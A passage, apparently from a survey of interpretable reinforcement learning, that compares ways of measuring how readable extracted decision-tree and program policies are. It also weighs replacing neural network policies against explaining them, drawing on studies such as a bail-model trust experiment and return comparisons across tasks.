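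*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a more informative score. In each of two phases, readers predict the agent's action in four states and rate their confidence from 0.2 to 1. A correct prediction adds the confidence to the phase's total, and a wrong one subtracts it. The score is the second total minus the first. Suppose a reader gets two answers right and two wrong in the first phase, all with confidence 0.4, then gets all four right in the second with confidence 0.8. The totals are 0 and 3.2, so the score is 3.2. If readers see the explanation only after the first phase, the score estimates how much it helped, although practice may account for part of the gain. A test of an extracted policy should grade predictions against the original policy's actions.

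Many studies instead ask whether readers trust the system, which is a poor substitute. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. Its rules used race and gender, which law students had unanimously named as features to leave out. The researchers then produced three explanations with nearly equal fidelity and showed each of 41 law students either the model or one explanation:

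| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation without any of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with criminal history only | 98.2% | 88% |

Here "criminal history" means earlier jail terms and missed court dates, the two features the students most wanted to see. The misleading explanations were possible because other features carry much of the same information as race and gender. Each group had only about ten students, but the differences between groups were very large. The students had also been told that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. This model makes single decisions instead of controlling an agent, but a high-fidelity explanation of an agent can hide a feature in the same way.

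Trust can also fall for reasons unrelated to an explanation's quality. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), a study with 327 participants, found that low-fidelity explanations reduced trust in a moderately accurate system, but high-fidelity ones did not. When the system was highly accurate, any explanation reduced trust.

### Readable in form only

Because reader studies are expensive, Kohler and colleagues propose instead measuring the time a computer needs to choose one action and the size of the policy in bytes. They first rewrote every policy as a plain sequence of Python instructions, so that the measurements would include all the arithmetic inside a network. They then compared about 40,000 copies of trained networks, including linear formulas, trees and smaller networks.

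Trees were simpler than networks when judged by the time needed to choose an action, because each choice uses only one path through the tree. When judged by size, a compact network could be simpler than a large tree. No type of policy offered the best balance of simplicity and return on every task. A small network did best on the lunar lander, and a tree did best on Pong.

A reader may want to follow a single decision or to understand the whole policy, and the two measures correspond to these different aims. If VIPER's 9,757-node tree for HalfCheetah were balanced, following one decision would take about a dozen tests. A patient person could manage that but would still know very little about the nearly 5,000 other leaves.

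Even much smaller trees can be hard to read as a whole. Vos and Verwer trained a 29-node tree to swing up a pole hanging from a cart and keep it upright, and they say the tree may be too large to interpret exactly. They could still make out part of its strategy. When the cart is far to the left, the tree moves it right unless the pole is about to fall to the left. When the cart is far to the right, the tree does the reverse.

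Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves, but concede that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to understand than a smaller one. On cart-pole, removing rarely used branches reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without hurting performance. But a branch may be rarely used because it handles an emergency, and their check on the return prevents its removal only if that emergency occurs during testing.

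Pruning can also make a tree a worse description of the network without changing its score, because the score measures return, not fidelity. In one version of the lunar lander, the tree averaged 233 points before pruning and its network averaged 149, which suggests that the tree and network already behaved differently in important situations.

Counting a tree's leaves or bytes doesn't measure whether a reader knows what its features mean. For Ms. Pac-Man, Qian and colleagues used a network to compress the screen into 16 numbers, labelled F1 to F16. One path through the resulting tree leads to action 7 if F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08. A language model then turned this path into prose, but it could only restate the thresholds because nobody knows what F13 stands for.

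The lunar lander's features are physical quantities, so a path of the same length is understandable. For example, the tree fires the main engine if the craft is descending faster than a certain speed and its rotation is within a small threshold. Qian and colleagues acknowledge the difference and hope to use vision-language models to find features with recognisable meanings.

### Replacing the network or explaining it

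Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that important decisions call for models that are readable from the start. In her view, explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), opaque models are probably never necessary for such decisions, yet most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable alternative.

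The best argument for this position is that it makes most of the comparisons above unnecessary. If the tree itself drives the car, there is no second policy that could use different features or disagree in a rare state. Proofs and corrections then apply directly to the policy that runs. The bail study shows the danger of the alternative, since an explanation that was wrong in under 2% of cases still misled most of its readers.

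Replacing a neural network with a small decision tree often reduces return only slightly. Vos and Verwer compared trees of at most 16 leaves with neural networks on 17 tasks. The better of their two kinds of tree matched or beat the better of two networks on six tasks and came within 8% on another seven. On the remaining four, the tree's return was 12% to 39% lower. Picking the better tree for each task requires training both kinds. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes extracted programs that perform as well as the original networks and that people can edit.

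Results from two of these studies show how much the cost depends on the task (higher is better):

| Task | Network | Readable policy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 499.5 | Silva and colleagues |
| Tracking wildfires with drones | −86.7 | −36.4 | Silva and colleagues |
| Lunar lander | 87.7 | −78.4 | Silva and colleagues |
| Traffic lights | 29.8 | 28.2 | Vos and Verwer |
| Noughts and crosses against a random player | 0.98 | 0.86 | Vos and Verwer |
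| Swinging up a pole | 599 | 444 | Vos and Verwer |

The case for keeping the network is strongest where the readable policy does much worse, because being able to read a policy does not make it safer if it fails more often. Ringer and Tokic's trees for HalfCheetah and Walker2d lost about half of the return. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the state has 180 dimensions, none of the simpler policies that Kohler and colleagues extracted could solve the task.

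Replacing the original policy may also be impossible. An accident investigator has to explain the policy that was running at the time, and a regulator may have to assess a network that belongs to someone else. Asking for more than one explanation can reduce their risk of being misled. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore the bail model through various explanations, including how it treated different races and genders, only one trusted it. Six people are too few to show how reliable this approach is.

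Supporters of replacement can answer that a large drop in performance may come from the particular readable policy or from how it was trained. Silva and colleagues trained trees with gradual transitions between branches, and the best scored 97.9 on the lunar lander, more than the network. Its score fell to −88 only when they converted the tree to plain yes-or-no tests. Qian and colleagues found that a tree kept 81.8% of another lander network's return, while logistic regression kept 99.1%. Verma and colleagues' driving programs finished new tracks on which the networks crashed.

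Someone choosing between a network and a readable policy can measure the returns of several kinds of readable policy under the conditions of use. If the best one performs well enough and its intended readers can understand it, there is little reason to run the network. If the network is still needed, an extracted tree can suggest which inputs to change, but explaining the network's decisions requires testing how the network itself responds to those changes.
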